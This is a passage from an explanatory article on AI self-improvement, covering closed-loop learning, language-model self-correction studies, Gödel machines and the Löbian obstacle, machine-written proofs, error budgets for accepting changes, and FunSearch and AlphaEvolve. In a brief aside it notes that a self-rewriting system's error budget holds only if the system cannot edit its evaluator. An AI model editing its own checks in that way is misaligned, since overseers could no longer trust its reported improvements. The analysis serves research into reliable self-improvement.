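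Zenil and colleagues also compared closed and open loops experimentally. They built 11,250 small programs that each generate a sequence of 0s and 1s, chose 48 as hidden targets, and gave a learner the first eight bits of each target's sequence. The learner searched for programs that fitted this evidence, and more bits were added over 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the new bits came from the learner's own best guess. Its accuracy on later bits ended at 53.8%, little better than chance, and it identified the true program in 2.1% of cases. When the true program supplied a randomly chosen bit each round, accuracy reached 99.0% and the learner identified 87.5% of the programs. When the true program instead supplied whichever bit the learner was least certain about, the learner identified all 48.

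All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so anyone monitoring their internal consistency would not have seen that one of them had stopped learning. The rest of the result is mostly arithmetic. Singling out one program among 11,250 takes about 13.5 yes-or-no answers, and the learners started with eight. The learner that chose its own questions needed about five more, which the closed loop never received. A language model differs because it absorbed a great deal of outside evidence during training, and its first answer may not use all of it.

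### Symbolic model synthesis

Zenil and colleagues propose "symbolic model synthesis" as a remedy. The system constructs explicit candidate explanations, such as programs, equations or causal graphs, and works out what each one predicts. It then tests those predictions against something it doesn't control and keeps the explanations that pass.

A system given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, might propose the program "generate successive even numbers". The program predicts 10 and 12, which were not in the data, and the next observation can prove it wrong. A model that only reproduced the observed frequencies would not predict either number. Many other programs fit the same four numbers but give different numbers later, so the system needs a way to decide which programs to take seriously.

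The Coding Theorem Method, which Zenil helped to develop, ranks candidates by simplicity. The ideal measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that produces an object, its Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, but no algorithm can compute this for every object. The coding theorem offers a way round. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a random program outputs $x$. Then

$$-\log_2 m(x) = K(x) + O(1)$$

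where $O(1)$ is an error that stays below some constant. Objects with short programs are the ones that random programs produce often. The method therefore runs a very large number of small computing machines and counts how many output each string. If one machine in eight outputs a string, its estimated complexity is 3 bits, and if one in 1,024 does, it is 10 bits.

The number of machines grows so quickly with their size that the method only works directly on short strings. For larger objects, researchers cut the object into blocks and combine the estimates, which can miss patterns that span blocks. For short strings, the unknown constant can matter as much as the complexity itself. The method can also only propose explanations, not confirm them.

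Zenil and colleagues tested program search on the same kind of binary sequences. Each predictor was given 16 bits and predicted the next 64. A small neural network trained on those 16 bits got 54.4% right. A predictor that weighted programs by their length, the one closest to the Coding Theorem Method, got 65.4%. The best result, 74.8%, came from averaging all the programs that fitted the evidence, without favoring short ones.

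Searching among programs helped, but the preference for short ones didn't improve average accuracy. The comparison also favored the search, because the list of candidates always included the true program, while the network started from scratch with 16 bits of data. A large language model that can write programs would be a fairer comparison.

The remedy Zenil and colleagues propose doesn't require a separate symbolic module, so it can include a system that corrects its own code. This breadth makes their thesis more plausible but less distinctive, since many coding agents already write programs, test them and keep what works. They say the thesis would be refuted by a system that keeps making externally verified discoveries across changing fields without building explanations of this kind or relying on independent evaluation.

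### What digit prediction shows about language models

In the revised paper, Zenil and colleagues also ask whether language models already approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can run it in full, so they built a small version from 177,591 simple generators of sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

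The test relies on the guarantee that a predictor which mixes several methods, and gives one of them a weight of 0.10, always assigns the data at least a tenth of the probability that this method does. It therefore needs at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ more bits than that method to encode the data. The reference method was the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often the digits have appeared so far.

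The test covered 26 versions of openly available language models, from five families and with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. After 24 digits of its worst sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the reference code, the median was 36.5 behind, and the worst was 128 behind. Uniform random guessing loses about 38 bits over 24 digits. No model stayed within the allowance of 3.32 bits.

However, that allowance depends on the choice of 0.10, and a mixture that gave the code less weight would have a larger allowance. Zenil and colleagues therefore followed six models for up to 256 digits. The three closest to the limit stayed at a roughly constant distance from it, between about 7 and 13 bits, as a mixture with a smaller weight would. The other three kept getting further from the limit.

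This is decent evidence that these models are not near-ideal predictors when their output probabilities are read directly, but it has little bearing on self-improving agents. The test allowed the models no reasoning or code, and considered only the probabilities of three digits, which for one model meant discarding up to 83% of the probability it assigned. Some related measurements changed greatly when the team put a space between digits. An agent can write and run a program to find the pattern. It can also improve without being an ideal predictor, as long as some of its proposals are good and a reliable test identifies them. Zenil and colleagues themselves say the measurements don't limit what a larger system built around a language model could do.

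In a more relevant side result, models' departures from the reference class were more alike within a family than across families, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.29. If related models make related mistakes, a second copy of a model is a poor check on the first. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing another result and call it exploratory, so it is little more than a reason for caution.

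### Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

The imitation argument applies to a successor that learns from everything its parent writes. If the parent first throws out its bad answers, the successor learns from answers that are better on average, and the argument no longer applies. The question then is whether a model can recognise its bad answers without help.

Early tests of self-correction were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models by having them answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The models often couldn't tell whether their reasoning was right,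 and asking them to look for problems encouraged them to abandon correct answers.

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the true answers to decide when to stop correcting. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K. But this stopping rule makes almost any method look good. On the common-sense test, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Starting from the same 75.8%, a program that guessed at random among the remaining options whenever an answer was wrong would reach about 88% in two tries.

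Huang and colleagues found other comparisons that made self-correction look better than it was. In one writing task, the instructions for the review were clearer than those for the first draft. When the researchers used the clearer instructions for the first draft, it scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

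The success of voting is a point in favour of closed loops. A single answer from the same model was right 76.7% of the time, so voting added more than 11 percentage points without outside feedback. A successor trained on the majority answers would therefore learn from more accurate answers than its parent ordinarily gives. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, and once the successor reliably gives the majority answer, voting again won't change the result.

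The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their own mistakes on general tasks using only feedback they had been prompted to produce. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, when they had been trained for it at large scale, or on a few tasks that suited it unusually well.

### Do newer reasoning models correct themselves?

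Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and often revisit earlier steps. The survey identified this kind of large-scale training as promising, so the 2023 results may no longer apply.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated a model's ability to correct a mistake from its tendency to do so. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and defined the blind spot as

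$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of users' errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of about 65%, because its recovery rate is that much lower for its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Some of the errors were trivial, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, so the models had the knowledge to fix them.

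Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The example answers typically used to train ordinary models contain almost no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", while one collection of reasoning traces had a median of 170 per example. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced ordinary models' blind spot by 89.3% without further training.

Every answer in this test contained an error, so reconsidering was always right, and the results don't show that self-correction needs only the right prompt. A model working alone must also leave correct answers unchanged, and Huang and colleagues' models failed at this. Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When he presented these as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to detect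 them.

Other studies that insert errors also find that models can often recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some recovery in every model it tested, although all except the reasoning model R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, corrected in its written reasoning 42.7% of the errors inserted into school mathematics problems and 81.9% of those in a harder set. Models in the R1 family usually left the error in their written reasoning but still gave the right final answer, doing so in 55% to 78% of the school problems. A system that studies its own records to learn how it fixes mistakes would miss these corrections.

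Results differ when nobody inserts the error. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later reflections confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

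These figures somewhat understate the models' ability to correct themselves. When most first answers are right, there are few to correct. A model that starts at 70% and gains three points has corrected a net tenth of its errors. The study also doesn't count mistakes that a model corrected before it reached its first answer, and reasoning models may do most of their correcting then. That would explain why they do so well on Tsui's test but change so few finished answers.

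Kang and colleagues also trained ordinary models on reasoning traces with different amounts of reflection. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better correction for only 0.3. Training on text that looks like self-correction can therefore make a model more accurate even when it barely improves the model's ability to correct itself.

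Adding a correction procedure to a reasoning model doesn't seem to help much either. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared correction methods on common sense, mathematics and code, including some that use outside information. Many of the methods raised accuracy, especially on complex problems, but reasoning models gained little and took much longer.

Newer models are clearly better than those of 2023 at recovering from a mistake partway through their work. There is much less evidence that they can correctly judge whether a finished answer is wrong and then fix it. Most of these studies used small or older models, and the strongest current models may do better.

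### Training a model on its own verdicts

Even a weak judge could be useful if a system trained on its verdicts and repeated the process. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, worked out how much a model could gain this way. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of model $f$'s answers, and let $f[w_g]$ be the distribution of answers left after a judge $g$ has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

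$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, the same model generates answers and judges them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a problem and 60 are right. It then approves 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 70 it keeps, 71% are right, so the gap between accuracy before and after filtering is about 11 points. If it had approved three-quarters of each group, 60% of the answers it kept would be right and the gap would be zero. A model can only learn from its own judgments if it approves a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

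Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from several model families and had each model score its own answers. For small models such as Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every scoring method, even though the models solved some of the problems. For larger models it was often positive. With some scoring methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the computing power used in training. This encourages proponents because it suggests that stronger models have more to gain from their own judgement.

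But the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, just as quickly for larger models as for smaller ones. The example shows why. After training on the 70 approved answers, the model's mistakes are mostly of the 20 kinds it approved. If it approves them again, filtering removes none of them. Random errors of judgement would average out over several rounds, but a consistent misconception leads the model to approve the same mistakes every time. The models' answers also became less diverse, so there were fewer distinct answers to choose between.

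*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes a similar slowdown. It models improvement as driven by the gap between how well a language model checks solutions and how well it produces them, and progress slows as that gap shrinks. The gap may never reach zero, so a language model can stop improving while it is still better at checking solutions than at producing them.

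Self-improvement could continue if the judge improved along with the generator. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. Training models to give better answers did not make them better at checking answers, even on the same task, but training them only to check answers did improve the answers they gave. It may therefore help to train the judge directly, but developers then need a way to know which verdicts are correct.

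*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google, 2026) is the most direct test of a fully closed loop. The researchers gave models logic puzzles, without solutions, about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Each model wrote several answers to a puzzle, judged each answer repeatedly, and discarded those on which its verdicts were too divided. The researchers then trained each model to prefer the answers it had approved over those it had rejected. The training puzzles involved two or three people, and the test puzzles involved up to eight.

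The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, by the number of people in the puzzle.

| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| One round on its own verdicts | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Two rounds on its own verdicts | 74.2% | 46.9% | 20.3% | 43.3% |
| Three rounds on its own verdicts | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
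| One round on its own verdicts, then one with true solutions | 82.4% | 58.6% | 30.2% | 53.2% |

The model clearly improved without outside feedback, even on puzzles harder than those it trained on. But the gains shrank over the three rounds, from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. Those gains came from the best of several settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be, and with some settings another round lowered the score. Using true solutions in the second round added 12.5 points. Starting with easy puzzles and moving to harder ones brought the closed loop to 44.8%, still well short.

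Size made a large difference. A model with one billion parameters improved only from 7.8% to 8.4%. One with 12 billion, which criticised and revised its answers over several turns, reached 52.8%, almost the same as the 53.6% it reached with true solutions. This is the best evidence here that a capable model can replace an answer key, but it comes from one kind of puzzle, and the method used a lot of computing power. On broader reasoning problems, closed training produced modest gains, and some scores fell. Qi and colleagues conclude that closed training can bring out abilities a model already has, but doesn't reliably teach it to solve much harder problems.

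A puzzle with eight people has only 256 possible solutions, so the language model in a hybrid system could instead write a short program that checks each one against the statements. Running the program produces evidence that doesn't depend on the model's opinion of its own answer, but the model still has to translate the puzzle correctly. A program that misstates one person's claim will solve the wrong puzzle without any sign of error. A coding agent that writes its own tests runs the same risk, since one misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests.

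## Accepting a change only when it is proved better

A test suite can let a bad change through because it covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, and a short program can check each step without relying on anyone's judgement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving system that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

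### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs running side by side. One deals with the outside world and earns rewards, and any ordinary learning program will do for this. The other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite both. Its goal is to maximise its utility, which is typically the total reward it expects over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right]$$

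Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The proof searcher begins with axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Others record the machine's initial software, state limits on how the environment can respond to its actions, and define its rewards, costs and utility. The rest supply ordinary logic, arithmetic and probability. Because the axioms cover both the hardware and the code, the machine can prove theorems about what its own programs, including the proof searcher, will do. It can also add the current contents of its memory as a theorem, so its proofs can draw on experience.

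The searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's software, and then tries to prove that running it is worthwhile. It can extend a proof only with an axiom, an observation of this kind, or a valid inference from earlier lines, so it can't slip in an invalid step. The proof has to end with a statement of the form

$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

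The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finishes the check before $t_1$, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it keeps its present software and goes on searching.

### Why the change is "globally optimal"

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes the gain from any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. One rewrite would raise this to 12 points but delete the proof searcher. If the machine waits, in five hours it will find a rewrite that earns 15 points an hour. Switching now would earn 1,200 points, and waiting would earn 5 × 10 + 95 × 15 = 1,475. Because switching now is worse, the machine can't prove that it should switch if its axioms are true. If the first rewrite kept the searcher and still found the second one on time, switching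 would be better, earning 1,485 points.

For this reason, Schmidhuber calls an approved change globally optimal. A simpler system might take the first improvement it found and get stuck with it, while a Gödel machine must first prove that waiting would be worse. But the change is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function, remaining time and initial proof searcher. The resulting program may not be the best possible one, and the theorem does not guarantee the machine will ever find a rewrite it can approve.

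The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't contradict each other. Consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms include the false claim that a disk never fails, the machine may correctly prove from them that deleting its backups is an improvement, and then lose its data when the disk fails.

### Why the design has stayed on paper

Some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements about arithmetic unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt changes without proof because they tried them and they worked.

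A rewrite that tells a coding agent's language model to read the failing test before it edits anything might well help. Proving this would require axioms describing how billions of weights respond to the new instruction and which bugs people will report. The axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) say the practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system.

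Searching for proofs also takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and gives each one running time in proportion to a probability assigned in advance. If there are 20 possible instructions, a particular program of 30 instructions has a probability of 1 in $20^{30}$. The search may then take about $10^{39}$ times as long as the program needs. This factor counts as a constant in Schmidhuber's efficiency theorem because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task. The machine could later switch to a faster searcher, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof for that switch.

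Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing a Gödel machine. They built a virtual machine to run a version written in self-modifying assembly code, and in 2011 they used that experience to refine the design and describe a family of variants with different proof searchers. In 2012 they examined how a program can inspect and change its own running state, which is awkward because reading the state can change it. This work solved some of the engineering problems of self-reference, but it did not produce a machine that proved and made useful improvements to itself. Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) write in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* that there was no feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived. One of those agents is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests instead of proofs.

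### Trusting a successor

Even with true axioms and unlimited computing power, a system that requires proof has trouble approving a successor that also requires proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor built on the same pattern, which can approve another, and so on.

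The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Then

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". In words, $T$ can prove "if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$. It cannot vouch for its own proofs in general.

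This follows from Gödel's result that no such system can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ could prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ but not $\varphi$. Then adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ would give a consistent new system. The new system could prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, since $\varphi$ is false, and therefore that adding "$\varphi$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction. This would be a proof of its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's result.

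Now suppose that version 1 of an agent manages a database and must never lose a record. It takes an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. Version 2 follows the same rule and uses the same system $T$, but it runs faster and can handle requests that version 1 has never received. Before version 1 can install version 2, it must prove in $T$ that doing so is safe.

Version 1 can prove from the code that version 2 will take an action only if $T$ proves the action safe. To approve version 2, it also needs to conclude that the action really is safe. Löb's theorem blocks this step for any action that version 1 can't already prove safe in $T$. Version 1 could prove each action safe in advance, but then it would be doing the work that version 2 was supposed to do. Version 2 is still as safe as version 1, as anyone who trusts $T$ from the outside can see.

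The same difficulty can arise in a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they permit are good, and the machine can't prove in general that the rewrites its own proof system permits are good. A faster sorting routine in the part that deals with the outside world doesn't necessarily raise this problem.

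One repair gives version 1 a stronger system, made up of $T$ plus an axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. Version 1 can then approve version 2, which reasons in $T$. But version 2 lacks the axiom, so it can't approve a version 3 that also reasons in $T$. An agent that starts with 100 layers of such axioms can approve only about 100 generations, each with a weaker system than its parent, which is a serious limit for an agent meant to keep improving indefinitely.

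Logicians can construct sequences of systems that never run out in this way, but too much trust in successors causes another problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If each version can prove that a later version will press the button, each can leave the job to the next, and the button never gets pressed.

Engineers could instead keep the same proof checker for every version. Version 1 then only has to prove that version 2 submits its actions to the checker, which is a fact about version 2's code. The designers decide in advance to trust what the checker approves, so no version has to prove that this trust is justified. But no version can replace the checker or adopt a stronger logic, so the system can never improve this part of itself.

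Another approach doesn't require certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually comes to rely on its own future probabilities. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because the method doesn't have to prove that those probabilities are reliable. However, the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and its main guarantees apply only in the long run.

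### What machine-written proofs have changed

Writing proofs has become far easier since Schmidhuber's design. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely autonomously, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, reported similar progress with ordinary software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). By comparison, verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, once took 20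 person-years.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude's proofs cover all inputs under 64 megabytes, far more than anyone could test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether programs started from 239 such tests will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and they don't show that the libraries give the right answers. A compression library that always returned an empty file could still be proved crash-free, unless the test also checked the output.

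A stronger proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do. Specifications are easy to get wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark for writing verified code and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modelling the right thing. The software that verified code runs on can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing of a verified compression program that uncovered a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used to write and check the proofs.

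Even if a self-rewriting system's new code is proved correct, the system may not be better. The agent whose editing tool overwrote whole files is an example. Claude might now be able to prove that a new tool changes only the requested lines in any file. But whether the agent then repairs more bugs also depends on how its language model uses the tool and which bugs come up, and nobody has reliable axioms for either.

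Some improvements can be proved in practice. If the system can prove that a new routine always gives the same output as the old one in fewer steps, it can adopt the routine without testing it on bug reports. Proofs can also protect properties that every later version should keep. But many changes that make coding agents more capable alter what the agents do, and those changes still need evidence from trials. Language models have made proofs much easier to find, but they have done much less to supply true axioms about themselves and the world.

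### Limiting the risk of a bad change

Most self-rewriting systems therefore rely on tests, including one that Schmidhuber helped develop. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, approximates the optimal self-improving machine by using the performance of an agent's descendants to guide the search. However, test scores partly reflect luck, and a system that tries enough changes will eventually accept one that passed by luck. If it tests 40 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%.

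Wu and colleagues control this risk with an error budget for the system's whole life. If the total budget is $\delta$, one way to divide it is to let the $k$th test wrongly accept a change with a probability of at most

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With a budget of 5%, the limit is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and about 0.045% for the tenth. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is therefore at most 5%, provided each test is valid and the system can't edit the evaluator or the record of the budget.

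Stricter tests need more evidence. Suppose the old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen problems, and the new version is truly better by $\mu$ on average. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues show that the system will accept the change with a probability of at least $1-\beta$ if the number of problems $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

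About 8,100 problems are enough to give the first test an 80% chance of accepting a gain of five percentage points, and about 13,100 are enough for the tenth. For a gain of one point, the first test needs about 203,000. At a dollar per attempt, testing both versions on that many problems would cost about $400,000. Other tests can be more efficient, but small gains still take many more problems to confirm than large ones.

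Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small image classifier. The proposed changes were only different learning rates (how strongly each training step adjusts the weights), which is a very limited kind of self-improvement. The system accepted the first candidate, which beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points in 25,000 comparisons. It rejected the second candidate, which had looked 0.4 points better during development but lost that advantage in the confirmation test.

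The lifetime budget doesn't always beat simpler rules. In a numerical task with 2,000 runs, accepting any change that passed a quick screen let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The budget prevented all of these and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about nine times as many comparisons. Applying an ordinary 5% limit to each test did just as well with fewer comparisons. In some simulated settings, the system ended up worse with the budget because it rejected more useful changes, and nearly all of the additional errors it prevented were changes with no effect.

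An average score can also rise while the system gets worse at tasks it used to solve. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures gains on failed tasks separately from changes on tasks the agent previously solved. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a new scaffold repairs enough of them to raise the overall score by 8 points. If performance on the other 60% changes by at most 10 points on average, the overall score can lose at most 6 points, so the new version must be at least 2 points better, before allowing for measurement error.

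This rule limits how far the agent can improve. If the agent already solves 95% of its tasks, the same allowance of 10 points permits a loss of 9.5 points overall, while the most it can gain is 5, so the rule can't approve any change, even a harmless one. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses, which raises the limit. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains get smaller and confirming them can take more trials.

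An acceptance rule of this kind approved only 2 of 288 outputs in an experiment on data-science coding problems. When Cai and colleagues retested the outputs on separate problems, between 26% and 39% from each of three generation methods appeared to meet the target, though these estimates were very uncertain. One rejected output improved performance on those problems by at least 5.6 points. The system could generate useful changes but often lacked the evidence to accept them.

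A fixed error budget can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a limit to how strongly the evidence in any single test can favour a change, the expected number of changes the system will ever accept is finite. For example, if the evidence can never favour a real improvement by more than 1,000 to 1, a 5% budget allows at most 50 acceptances on average, even if the system runs forever. A system can escape this limit by collecting more evidence for later tests, but then each new improvement tends to take more work to confirm.

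## Improving programs and models against a fixed checker or score

Evidence is much easier to collect when a program can score each proposal exactly. For example, fitting one more sphere around a central one may be very hard, but counting the spheres and checking that none overlap is easy. Several research groups have built systems for problems like this, in which a language model proposes solutions and a fixed program scores them. A bad proposal wastes little more than the computing time needed to reject it.

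### How the search works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which looks for solutions by improving the programs that generate them. The user supplies a scoring function and a working program with one part marked for improvement. FunSearch picks earlier versions of that part from a database, shows them to a frozen language model and asks for a better one. It then runs and scores the new version, and stores it if it works.

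Suppose the task is to pack items into bins as they arrive, and the score is the percentage of bin space filled. The database holds three packing rules, which score 90, 92 and 93. FunSearch favours better programs without always picking the best. It picks a program with score $s_i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where a lower temperature $T$ makes the preference for high scores stronger. With $T = 1$, the chances are 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. (Strictly, FunSearch applies the formula to groups of programs with identical scores, and favours the shorter programs within a group.)

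Suppose FunSearch draws the rules that scored 92 and 93. It gives both to the model, which writes four new rules. One crashes and another puts an item in a bin with no room for it, so FunSearch discards them. The other two score 91 and 94, and both go into the database. In the next round, the rule that scored 94 has a 64% chance of being picked and the one that scored 91 has a 3% chance. The weaker rule is worth keeping because it may contain an idea that works well when combined with something else. FunSearch also runs several separate populations of programs, and every four hours it replaces the worst half of these populations with copies of good programs from the rest.

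Most of FunSearch's proposals are useless, and the experiments used about a million of them. Rejecting a bad proposal takes little compute, so the language model only has to be right occasionally. One problem was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three in a line, in a space where each coordinate can take only three values. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. The researchers used a fast language model rather than the best one available, and the results didn't depend much on which model they used.

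The resulting programs can also work on problems that weren't used to develop them. FunSearch developed one packing rule on small problems. On the largest problems in a standard test collection, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% more for the better of two widely used rules.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) scaled up this approach at Google DeepMind. FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. It uses much stronger models from Google's Gemini family and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It can also use about 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single proposal.

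Novikov and colleagues tested how much AlphaEvolve's components matter on two mathematical problems. The search did worse when the model always started from the same initial program, and when its instructions left out background on the problem. On one of the problems, a single small model also did worse than the usual mixture of models. This result matters for self-improvement because it means that improving Gemini should also improve AlphaEvolve.

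### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. Other methods that take fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike AlphaEvolve's, they don't extend to larger matrices by recursion.

The saving grows with recursion, which treats a large matrix as a 4×4 matrix whose entries are smaller matrices, each divided the same way. To multiply two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns each, Strassen's method takes $49^5$ multiplications, or about 282 million, and the new one takes $48^5$, or about 255 million. That is about 10% fewer, although running time also depends on additions and on moving data.

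AlphaEvolve found the new method indirectly, by starting from a standard program that searches for such methods and improving that program through 15 successive changes. It took a similar approach to more than 50 open mathematical problems, matching the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beating it in about 20%. Some of the search programs it developed were good at making large early gains, and later ones were good at refining nearly optimal solutions. AlphaEvolve was therefore improving the tools used to find better solutions, but each tool served one problem, and the loop that produced the tools stayed the same.

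It also improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if much of its processing capacity is free. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for choosing among the machines that can run a job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

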